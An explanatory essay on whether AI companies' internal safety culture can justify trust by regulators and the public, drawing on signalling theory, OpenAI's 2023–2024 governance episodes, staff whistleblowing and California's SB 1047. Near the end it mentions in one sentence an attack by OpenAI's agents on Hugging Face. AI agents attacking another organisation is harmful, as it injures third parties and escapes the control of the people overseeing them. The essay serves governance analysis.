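# Internal safety culture at AI companies as a basis for regulators' and the public's trust

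## Why outsiders cannot check what a laboratory's staff believe

Safety culture is the set of shared beliefs and habits that govern how an organisation's staff treat risk when no rule or supervisor forces the choice. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986 in their report on the Chernobyl accident. Aviation, medicine and banking later adopted it, though bankers and their supervisors usually say "risk culture". It is now part of the debate over how far governments and the public should trust the companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies test their own models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and still make most release decisions themselves. Some ask for trust by saying that their staff take the risks seriously. Several have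 also published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them.

Suppose a company tells a regulator that its researchers care deeply about catastrophic risk. The regulator can only ask the researchers whether they mean it, and they will say yes. Suppose another company hands over a signed record showing that on 3 March a model failed a required test of whether it would help with cyberattacks, that the manager responsible refused to approve the release, and that the launch slipped by six weeks while engineers repaired the fault. Both companies may be telling the truth, but the regulator can check the second company's account by asking for the test logs, questioning the manager, comparing the dates with the original launch plan, and requesting the same form for the last five models.

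The manager's approval in this example is a formal control, meaning a defined organisational procedure, such as a required test, sign-off, audit or incident log, that someone is answerable for and that leaves a record. The test log and the signed refusal are documentary evidence, meaning records, such as logs, minutes, test results and approvals, that staff make in the course of work and that a third party can inspect later. Information is legible when it is in a form that an outsider can read, compare and check. Legibility is separate from quality, because a laboratory can have an excellent culture that outsiders cannot read, and a weak control can be thoroughly documented.

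The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) uses the term in a more demanding sense. It defines safety culture as the assembly of characteristics and attitudes that gives safety issues, as an overriding priority, the attention their significance warrants. Under this definition, an organisation either has a safety culture or lacks one. The neutral sense also includes bad safety cultures, such as that of a laboratory whose staff approve every release without proper scrutiny.

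### How far down an outsider can see

In *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, the MIT organisational psychologist Edgar Schein (2010) divides a group's culture into three levels by how visible each is to an observer. Artefacts are the most visible level and include buildings, dress, observed behaviour, charters, organisation charts and even the published list of company values. Espoused beliefs and values come next, and are the reasons members give for what they do. The deepest level consists of basic assumptions, which members take so much for granted that they find any other behaviour inconceivable. Schein considers these assumptions the essence of the culture and the other two levels its manifestations.

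An outsider to an AI company can see some of its artefacts and hear its espoused values, but cannot safely infer from either the underlying assumptions that drive its staff's behaviour. Schein warns that artefacts are easy to observe but very difficult to decipher. The Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, for example, but the Egyptian ones were tombs, while the Mayan ones were both tombs and temples. Espoused values may match what drives behaviour, or they may be rationalisations or hopes for the future. Hewlett-Packard professed consensus and teamwork, perhaps sincerely, as "the HP Way", but engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

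A launch record is also an artefact, so a regulator who reads it is no closer to knowing what the staff assume. If the record is better evidence than the statement, it must be because of how it was produced and what she can check it against.

Schein thought outsiders could uncover an organisation's underlying assumptions with insiders' help. *Organizational Culture* (Schein, 1983) lists four methods: interviewing new members and the people who induct them; reconstructing what the organisation did in past crises, and why; interviewing founders and leaders about their beliefs; and working through puzzling observations with an insider. He considered the last method indispensable because insiders have stopped noticing their own assumptions and need an outsider's questions to become aware of them.

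In *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, written for the IAEA, Schein (2014) doubted that questionnaires capture more than selected elements of a culture, and he preferred group interviews. A colleague of his asks workers which rules are important, whether it is ever all right to break them, and, if so, why. The answer to the last question is the most revealing. In one New York case, workers in manholes had not worn their safety glasses on a hot day because the glasses steamed up and they could not see what they were doing.

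Interviews like these take time and require a company willing to give access to its staff. They produce one interviewer's interpretation of what staff said. A second regulator, a court or a journalist could check that interpretation only by repeating the interviews, with staff who would by then know the questions.

An interviewer also may not know whose culture they have found. Schein distinguished executives, who attend mostly to finances, from engineers, who want to design human error out of the system, and from operators, who cope with the surprises. Each group has its own assumptions about safety, and he doubted that a single set could be attributed to a whole organisation. A laboratory's claim that its staff care about catastrophic risk could therefore be true of the people who run its safety tests but not of those who set its launch dates.

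### The argument in steps

The case against resting public trust on culture combines several observations:

1. Sincerity is private. A researcher knows whether she worries about catastrophe, and everybody else has to infer it from what she says and does. The IAEA's advisers expected that anyone in the nuclear industry who read their description of a good safety culture would reply, "But this is what we do already".
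2. A company that lacks the concern can make the same statement as a company that has it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, draw out what this does to a market. Responsible developers bear higher safety costs, while less cautious competitors make similar claims for less money.
3. Staff and leaders change. Schein noted that new leaders and new members bring their own views of reality into a group and so keep transforming its culture. A regulator who relied on the people she met in March may be dealing with others by the autumn. A company can rewrite its rules too, of course, but if the rules are public then outsiders can compare the old text with the new.
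4. Sincere people can be mistaken, and their managers can overrule them. Brundage and colleagues point to groupthink, the habit in close-knit teams of suppressing doubts and explaining warnings away. They also describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule.
5. A regulator has to justify her decisions to others. If she clears one company and stops its competitor, the competitor, a court and the legislature can all ask why. "Their people struck me as more sincere" is an answer that none of them can examine.

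The fact that sincerity is private matters less to this argument than it seems to. People judge each other's motives all the time, and criminal courts convict on findings about intent. But courts infer intent from conduct, messages and documents, all of which both sides can contest, so the example favours documentary evidence if anything. The regulator's duty to give reasons matters more. Even if she could read minds and knew which company was careful, she would still have to justify her decision and would have no evidence to show others.

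A regulator ultimately wants to know whether the company will hold back a dangerous model. Even certainty that the staff are sincere would not settle this, because sincere people can make mistakes. Their concern makes the company more likely to hold the model back, but somebody also has to run the right test, read it correctly and have the authority to stop the launch.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

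Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) explains why such statements can carry so little information. It models a better-informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, whose action then determines the welfare of both. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reveals only which range contains the truth.

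An invented numerical example shows the mechanism. Suppose the quality of a company's precautions is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows it. The regulator grants as much freedom as she expects the precautions to merit, and the company wants 0.1 more than they merit. Exact reports are then useless, because every company would overstate its figure and the regulator would know it. A coarse report of "below 0.3" or "above 0.3" can still be credible. The regulator answers the low report with 0.15 and the high report with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A company exactly at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both answers. A company below 0.3 therefore prefers the low answer and a company above it prefers the high one, so both have reason to be truthful. If the company wants at least 0.25 more than its precautions merit, even the coarse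 report fails and the regulator learns nothing.

How much outsiders can learn from what a company says therefore depends on how far the two sides' interests coincide. *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, shows that full revelation is possible when interests are the same, but that when they are directly opposed, talk is no more informative than "babbling", meaning messages unrelated to the truth. AI companies and regulators are somewhere in between. Neither wants a catastrophe, but a careless company wants to be judged trustworthy just as much as a careful one does. If a statement that took no effort or risk to make could earn that judgment, both kinds of company would soon make it.

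In verifiable disclosure, by contrast, the informed party can withhold information but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum. Most of what companies tell regulators falls between them. Anyone who has seen the logs could expose a company that invents a test result, but a company that exaggerates its concern for safety risks almost nothing, because no particular fact would contradict it. An audited record comes close to verifiable disclosure, and a company's refusal to produce one is also informative.

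The other way to be believed is to do something that an impostor would find too costly. The economist Michael Spence's classic 1973 model of such costly signals uses education as its example. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Koessler 2008), a set of lecture slides, gives a simple numerical version. Workers have an ability of 1 or 3, employers cannot see which, and competition makes employers pay what they expect a worker to be worth. Education adds nothing to productivity, and it costs the less able worker 3 but the able worker only 1. If employers pay 3 to educated workers and 1 to everyone else, education raises a worker's wage by 2, which is more than it costs the able worker but less than it costs the less able one. Only able workers therefore get an education, so employers are right to treat it as a sign of ability.

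An expensive signal distinguishes careful companies from careless ones only if sending it is a smaller net sacrifice for the careful ones. A delayed launch plausibly meets this condition. Both kinds of company lose revenue, but the careful one also gets a reduction in risk that it wanted anyway, while the careless one gains only reputation. If the reputation were valuable enough, say because a large government contract depended on it, the careless company would delay too, just as the less able worker would enrol if a degree raised wages by 4. A delay is also better evidence if it was not meant as a signal. Staff who logged a failed test months before any regulator asked were probably not trying to impress one.

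### A worked example

The following figures are also invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that, of 100 AI companies, 60 are careful and 40 are careless. An outsider who knows nothing else about a company gives it a 60% chance of being careful. Of the careful companies, 95% publicly declare that they take catastrophic risk seriously, as do 90% of the careless ones. Half of the careful companies and 10% of the careless ones have an audited record of delaying a launch after a failed test.

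| What the outsider finds | Careful companies (of 60) | Careless companies (of 40) | Chance that the company is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public statement of concern | 57 | 36 | 61% |
| No such statement | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| An audited record of a delayed launch | 30 | 4 | 88% |
| No such record after a search | 30 | 36 | 45% |

The last column gives the share of companies in each row that are careful, which is 57 out of 93 for the statement and 30 out of 34 for the record. How far each should change an outsider's estimate depends on how much more common it is among careful companies than among the others. The statement is only slightly more common among careful companies, by a ratio of 95 to 90, so it raises the estimate by about one percentage point. The record is five times as common among careful companies as among the others.

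If a company declined to express concern, the estimated probability that it is careful would drop to 43%, a far larger change than expressing concern could produce. Every company therefore has a good reason to express concern, and the more of them do, the less informative it is. Half of the careful companies have no record, perhaps because none of their models ever failed a required test, so a regulator who treated a missing record as proof of carelessness would be wrong about 30 of the 66 companies without one.

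The 88% is also only a probability that the company is careful. It is not a probability that its next model is safe.

### Three claims about culture

People arguing about AI companies often conflate three claims: that culture does not matter, that nobody can know what a company's culture is, and that culture cannot serve as proof to the public.

Most people who study dangerous industries would say that culture matters. In the foreword to IAEA (2002), a report on the subject, Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, called engineered safeguards and formal management systems essential and the commitment of the workforce equally important. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that formal standards for AI will not be enough without a change in the industry's safety culture, which they found severely lacking.

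A culture can still be known in part. The IAEA's advisers argued that although attitudes are intangible, they have tangible effects, which an assessor can use to test those attitudes. Bernard (2018), in *Safety Culture Oversight*, describes a model for recording and assessing observations of culture at nuclear installations. Audits of safety culture are common in aviation, according to Manheim and colleagues. In a passage quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, Schein recommended looking for mismatches between what an organisation does and what its managers profess, then asking what drives the difference. But assessing culture is difficult, and Schein (1990), in *Organizational Culture*, found little agreement on what the concept means or how to observe and measure it. The IAEA's advisers offered their own list of questions as an aid to self-examination, not as a yes-or-no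 checklist, so it is more useful to an operator trying to improve than to an outsider seeking a verdict.

The observability argument supports the narrowest claim, that culture cannot serve as public proof. Someone who spends six months inside a laboratory may become convinced that its staff are careful, and she may be right, but people who were not there cannot check her impression. If the incidents and decisions that convinced her were recorded, she can share those records, but her audience is then relying on the records.

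### Objections

Companies can produce records for show, and Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, has raised the general form of this worry for more than 25 years. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, he described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. He worried that organisations learn to produce whatever auditors check, so that audits reassure the public without revealing much about the work. Sociologists of organisations use the term "decoupling" for a related problem, in which a firm adopts a formal structure because outsiders expect one but carries on its daily work without it. The result is paper compliance, in which records satisfy an inspector while staff do the work differently, as happened at Boeing.

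In the invented figures, if 16 of the 40 careless companies learn to produce convincing records of delay, instead of 4, a record raises the chance that a company is careful only to 65%. If careless companies produce such records as often as careful ones do, the records are worthless as evidence. The objection is therefore right that a record's value depends on how hard it is to fake. But a delay is much harder to fake than a sentiment. The company must either hold back a product or forge logs, messages and dates that agree with each other, and then rely on the silence of everyone who knows. Faking is harder still when outside auditors choose which launches to examine. Outsiders can also investigate a record they suspect is staged, which they mostly cannot do with a conviction.

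Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, treats the audit trail as a formative process: people who repeatedly produce auditable accounts of their work come to think about the work in those terms. Their attention drifts towards whatever leaves a good trail, even if nobody forges anything, so closer checking does not remove the problem. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors, too, can easily focus on what is "most legible" instead of what matters most for risk. A laboratory might keep spotless records on its public chatbot and hardly any on the internal tools that its own engineers run with much wider permissions. Documentary evidence can reassure an outsider only about what it covers, so she also has to ask what it leaves out.

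Another objection is that rules do not cover what nobody foresaw, and that culture matters most in those cases. Manheim and colleagues recall, for example, that developers assumed text-only models could not carry out multi-stage projects until early 2023, when programs such as AutoGPT chained together many calls to a model and had it pursue plans. No internal audit had tested for that. Safety then depends on an employee who notices something odd and says so, and on colleagues who listen.

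These are good reasons for companies to cultivate such employees, but they do not help an outsider tell which companies have them. Some controls do not require anyone to foresee the particular danger. A company can give junior staff the power to halt a launch for any serious reason, and log each concern they raise along with the answer. Manheim and colleagues cite crewed spaceflight, where managers gave lower-level decision-makers more veto power if they noticed problems. The veto is useless if everyone is afraid to use it, but if the log contains no concerns from two years of rapid releases, an outsider has good reason to ask why.

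The hardest objection is that controls depend on culture. Somebody has to run the test properly, record the bad result and refuse to sign off when refusing is unpopular. The IAEA's advisers held that sound procedures are not fully adequate if staff practise them mechanically, and Schein's manhole workers had a clear rule about safety glasses, but the rule alone was not enough. If the people who keep the records are careless or frightened, the records will be unreliable, so an outsider who relies on documents to avoid judging culture still has to judge it.

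Paperwork cannot replace a good safety culture, because its reliability depends on the honesty of the people who produce it. A company's statement that it cares about safety is not evidence either, since a company with a bad culture will say the same. Outsiders can avoid depending on a single group's honesty by having someone else repeat a sample of the tests, comparing approval forms with messages from the same week, and asking who wrote each document and what they stood to gain. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff for much the same reason. If staff describe a habit of cutting corners, the auditors have a clue to where safeguards may be weak and can look there for evidence they can show to others.

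## OpenAI in 2023 and 2024: what departing staff revealed

Between November 2023 and June 2024, the public learned a good deal about how people inside OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dealt with risk. The information came out after directors dismissed the chief executive, researchers resigned, and someone leaked contracts to a journalist; very little came from routine disclosure. Each time, outsiders had believed something reassuring that was wrong, and in most cases the company already had records that showed it was wrong.

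### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

Until late 2023, people could cite OpenAI's board as a reason to trust the company. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and when it restructured in 2019 to raise capital, the nonprofit's directors stayed in charge. Most of them were independent and held no equity. The directors could remove the chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 they removed Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work.

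The announcement contained no examples. Staff rebelled, and four days later the board decided to rehire Altman. Three of the directors behind the dismissal then left the board: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Outsiders knew that people who had observed Altman closely had lost confidence in him, but could not tell whether those people were right.

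In December, OpenAI (2023) announced that Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the crisis, had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the old board had stated its reasons accurately and acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the board's decision to remove him to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

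An independent firm with access to that many documents is about as good a source as an outsider could want, but the public received only a few paragraphs, which the client published. The *New Yorker* reported in April 2026, in an investigation that Tech Brew summarised, that the review had produced no written report. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the summary with the findings.

More detail emerged in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board", and spoke of misunderstandings,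 according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI. But Musk mainly complained that the founders had turned a charity into a business, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman had been candid.

WilmerHale's finding that product safety did not drive the decision is compatible with most of what the directors said. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board was exercising meaningful oversight when the stakes for safety were about to rise. A director can have such doubts without thinking any current product is dangerous, but if she cannot rely on what management tells her, she has no good way of knowing whether one is. The *New Yorker*'s account is harder to reconcile with the summary because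 it includes allegations that Altman had deceived directors about safety protocols.

Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before Altman's dismissal. A formal requirement that safety reviewers send their results and approvals straight to the directors might have settled the matter sooner, because the directors could have compared them with Altman's account as they went along. The public would still have seen nothing unless the board published the comparison or an outside auditor read the minutes.

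### Toner and McCauley against self-governance

In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and that governments therefore have to regulate. Their experience supports the argument because OpenAI was close to a best case for self-governance. Its independent directors held no shares, had a duty to the nonprofit's mission and could dismiss the chief executive. After they dismissed Altman, he got his job back, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. A board of shareholders' representatives would presumably have been less willing to dismiss him.

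OpenAI's answer relies on the WilmerHale review, which found that the old board had acted hastily, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. On this view, the directors failed because they handled the dismissal badly, so we could learn little from their failure about self-governance itself. The company also enlarged the board, adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors.

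This reply has some merit, because one clumsy dismissal at one company is weak evidence for a general claim, and a more careful board might have kept the staff's support. But the old board's complaint was about what management told it, and none of the changes that OpenAI listed let outsiders see what management tells the directors. Outsiders who doubt the present directors are in much the same position as those who doubted the former ones in 2023 and had to take Altman's word.

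### The compute pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), dated 5 July, announced a team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, that would work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company made a measurable commitment to the effort, promising it 20% of the compute it had "secured to date". Leike remarked that this "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter that OpenAI had "armed" the new team with 20% of its compute.

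OpenAI had promised less than that. Its four-year pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023, not what the company bought later. In the body of the announcement, OpenAI also dedicated the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, which it expected many teams to work on, and did not reserve it for the Superalignment team.

Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 remaining members. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work all said it had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request more in between, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. One source said that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year,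 or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

These readings differ greatly. Suppose the chips secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year.

| Reading of the pledge | Due by May 2024 | Due by July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | about 17 | 80 |
| 5 units every year | about 4 | 20 |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then the rest | under 1 | 20 |

The *New Yorker* later put the team's share of compute at around 1% or 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. If that is a percentage of the same total, OpenAI was far behind on the first two readings and on schedule for the third. It could have disbanded the team and still claimed that it had until 2027 to use the compute on the problem through other teams. OpenAI did not comment to Kahn, and so did not clarify which reading it had intended.

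The company must have had the compute figures, since its executives set the budgets and refused the requests. A short quarterly statement of how much compute the team had received, out of what total and on what schedule, would have shown the shortfall by the autumn of 2023. An auditor could have checked the statement against the chips' usage logs. The definition of alignment research would have mattered as much as the figure, because a company under pressure could have counted ordinary product testing. Without such a statement, outsiders waited ten months, until people who feared for their jobs or equity spoke anonymously to a reporter.

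Under the signalling argument, a fifth of the compute would have been a costly signal if OpenAI had spent it. The announcement required very little of the company, but outsiders gave it credit for a sacrifice it had not yet made.

A count would not have explained why the compute went elsewhere. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in May 2024 that the company would focus more on testing the models it was developing and less on theoretical approaches to future ones. OpenAI also said it had moved the team's researchers into its broader research arm instead of keeping them "cloistered". Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that defence seriously, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Executives can honestly change their minds about which research makes AI safer, and a dated record of the decision and its reasons would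 have helped outsiders judge whether OpenAI's executives had done so or had lost interest.

### Leike's resignation

On 17 May 2024 Leike, who had just resigned, wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Fortune (2024), he added that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. In July 2023 he had helped announce the pledge. He may have been honest both times, but an outsider who relied on what he said in 2023 would have got the wrong impression.

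The evidence does not fully support a Lawfare writer's conclusion that the best explanation of the departures was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Leike's complaint about compute was specific, and five of Kahn's sources supported it. But his remark about culture was a judgment by someone who had lost an argument over priorities. His opponents may have cared about the risks but disagreed with him about how to address them.

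Kahn's sources also disagreed about the timing. Most said the problems grew worse after the board crisis, when the team lost Sutskever's influence, but one said they had existed from the start. If that source is right, the pledge was already empty when OpenAI made it, rather than undermined later when the team lost its protector in an internal struggle. Budget records could show which account is right. Records of which safety tests staff ran before each launch, and how long they had to run them, could likewise test Leike's claims about processes, though they would not show what his colleagues believed.

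### Contracts that kept former staff quiet

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for life, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. OpenAI told leavers that if they refused to sign, they would forfeit their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. For some, that equity was most of their wealth, or at least potentially worth millions of dollars. Former employees had said little in public before the report, which an outsider might have taken as a mildly good sign.

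Altman apologised and said that he "did not know this was happening" and "should have", Gizmodo reported. *Vox* then published company papers. According to Business Insider, Altman had signed documents, dated 10 April 2023, that gave sweeping powers to the holding company that handled the equity. Lakhani (2024) quotes *Vox* on a separation letter, signed by the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, that gave leavers 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their shares. A signature proves that the signer approved the text, though not that he read or remembered every clause, and it made it much harder for the executives to describe the terms as an accident.

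On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also released them from their non-disparagement terms, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual. A spokesperson told CNBC, in a report carried by NBC Los Angeles, that the old language "doesn't reflect our values or the company we want to be". That may be true, but OpenAI had been sending that language to departing employees, and the threat of losing equity can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

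An outsider could have discovered the non-disparagement agreement more easily than anything else in the case. It was a standard signed document, and an auditor with the right to request OpenAI's exit papers would have found it in an afternoon. It also affected people who went on to work in outside evaluation. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* is an online discussion in which former staff said whether the clause had bound them. One signatory described selling all their OpenAI equity to avoid a conflict of interest with the work of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They had assumed that OpenAI didn't mean the clause to be read strictly, because that reading seemed too absurd.

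### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They claimed that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how adequate their protective measures are and how serious the various risks are, but have only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with anyone else. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, they argued, but confidentiality agreements stopped employees from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower protection did not help much, because it covers illegal acts and most of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

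The signatories made four requests of the companies:

1. Make and enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or other economic benefits.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns with the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
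4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

William Saunders, who signed the letter, explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* why it asks for both the second principle, anonymous reporting, and the third, open criticism. A company can set up a hotline that reaches a single director, who can identify the caller and has reason to keep embarrassing matters quiet. It can also define "confidential" so broadly that staff cannot even tell outsiders that the company does not care whether its AI systems make fair decisions. Saunders thought it healthier for employees to air small concerns early, before a cover-up turns them into a larger story. He added that employees' praise "rings hollow" if they may say only positive things in public.

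Outsiders can judge whether a company has a culture of open criticism, which they cannot see directly, by whether current employees criticise it under their own names and keep their jobs. The letter unintentionally provides some evidence on this. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, and the only named current employee, Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind.

OpenAI's new hotline met part of the second request, but the company described it as a resource for employees and contractors and did not mention regulators or an independent body. Lawmakers took up related ideas in the whistleblower clauses of California's SB 1047 and the EU's code of practice.

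Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories accused companies of recklessness without offering many details. The signatories could answer that confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving any. This may well be true, but readers still can't tell whether a signatory knows something serious or has only a general worry. The proposed independent recipient for such concerns is the best way around this problem, since someone with technical knowledge could hear the details and publicly confirm that a concern was sound.

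### Staff as witnesses

Employees are well informed. They knew that executives were rejecting the Superalignment team's requests for chips, which outsiders could not easily have found out. But insiders' testimony tends to come late. The public heard about the rejected requests after ten months, and heard Toner testify two and a half years after she voted to dismiss Altman. Such testimony also comes from a few self-selected people. Those who lose an internal argument have more reason to leave and to talk than colleagues who won it or never noticed it, so a dozen critics tell us little about the average employee.

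A financial stake in a company gives staff a reason to stay quiet, which can make their criticism more believable. Sutskever put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, ABC7 News reported, so he had little financial reason to damage its reputation. Outsiders can also compare separate accounts, as two watchdog groups did in "The OpenAI Files". *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) describes this compilation of legal documents, press coverage and insiders' statements. Testimony is most useful when it is specific enough to direct an investigator to a record. Kahn's sources named an executive, a type of request and a budget cycle, which gives an auditor a clearer place to start than a statement that the culture has declined.

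In 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", compared with thirteen signatories of a letter two years earlier. That number makes it hard to dismiss their concern as the grievance of a few former employees. The signatures do not show what share of the industry's staff agrees, or whether the people who approve launches do.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. Giving up the shares makes it more likely that he believed his warning,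 but he could still be wrong.

Colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon while still employed (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development*, 2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger, a senior employee, could write this under his own name, so he probably works in a more open place than the anonymous signatories of 2024 did.

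Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers voiced more fear in private than in the press, and he did not accuse his colleagues of insincerity. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it well and raced anyway because they expected nobody else to behave responsibly. He hoped that warnings such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-hosting company Hugging Face would make it easier for American laboratories to agree on a slower pace. If he is right about Anthropic, its staff have much of the concern that companies cite when they ask for trust, but that concern has not led the company to slow down.

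He gave much less evidence about particular decisions. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners" or skip steps in oversight. A regulator would need the test results and approvals for specific models, including those from after he left, to find out whether anyone there has begun to do so.

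## California's SB 1047: company safety policies against state enforcement

In 2024 California nearly turned the safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted voluntarily into a legal duty. Senate Bill 1047, written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, passed the legislature at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. While it was pending, AI companies and their current and former staff wrote to lawmakers about who should judge whether a company's precautions are good enough. In their letters, the companies mostly relied on arguments other than their safety culture.

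Senator Scott Wiener had tried the idea before in SB 294, which he announced in September 2023, a few days before Anthropic published its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). His office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* says the bill would have required laboratories to "practice responsible scaling". They would have had to test their most advanced models rigorously and tell the state how they planned to respond to any risks they found.

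### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation, so most small companies would have stayed outside the law.

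The bill dealt only with "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted. The bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

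Before training a covered model, a developer had to adopt a safety and security protocol (SSP), its written plan for managing these risks. The plan had to describe a testing procedure, the conditions for shutting the model down and the procedure for changing the plan. Its requirements had to be objective and specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them.

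Several of the duties would have produced evidence that someone outside the development team could inspect.

| Duty in the final bill | Evidence it would have produced | Who could have read it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt an SSP before training | The plan, with the dates of any revisions | The public, with redactions; the Attorney General in full on request |
| Test the model before release | Tests and results, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the procedure | The auditor |
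| Hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 | A signed report on compliance and internal controls | The public, with redactions; the Attorney General in full on request |
| Certify compliance every year | A statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior | The Attorney General |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | An incident report | The Attorney General |
| Run an anonymous complaints channel | Complaints and replies, kept for at least seven years | Directors and officers whom the complaint did not implicate |

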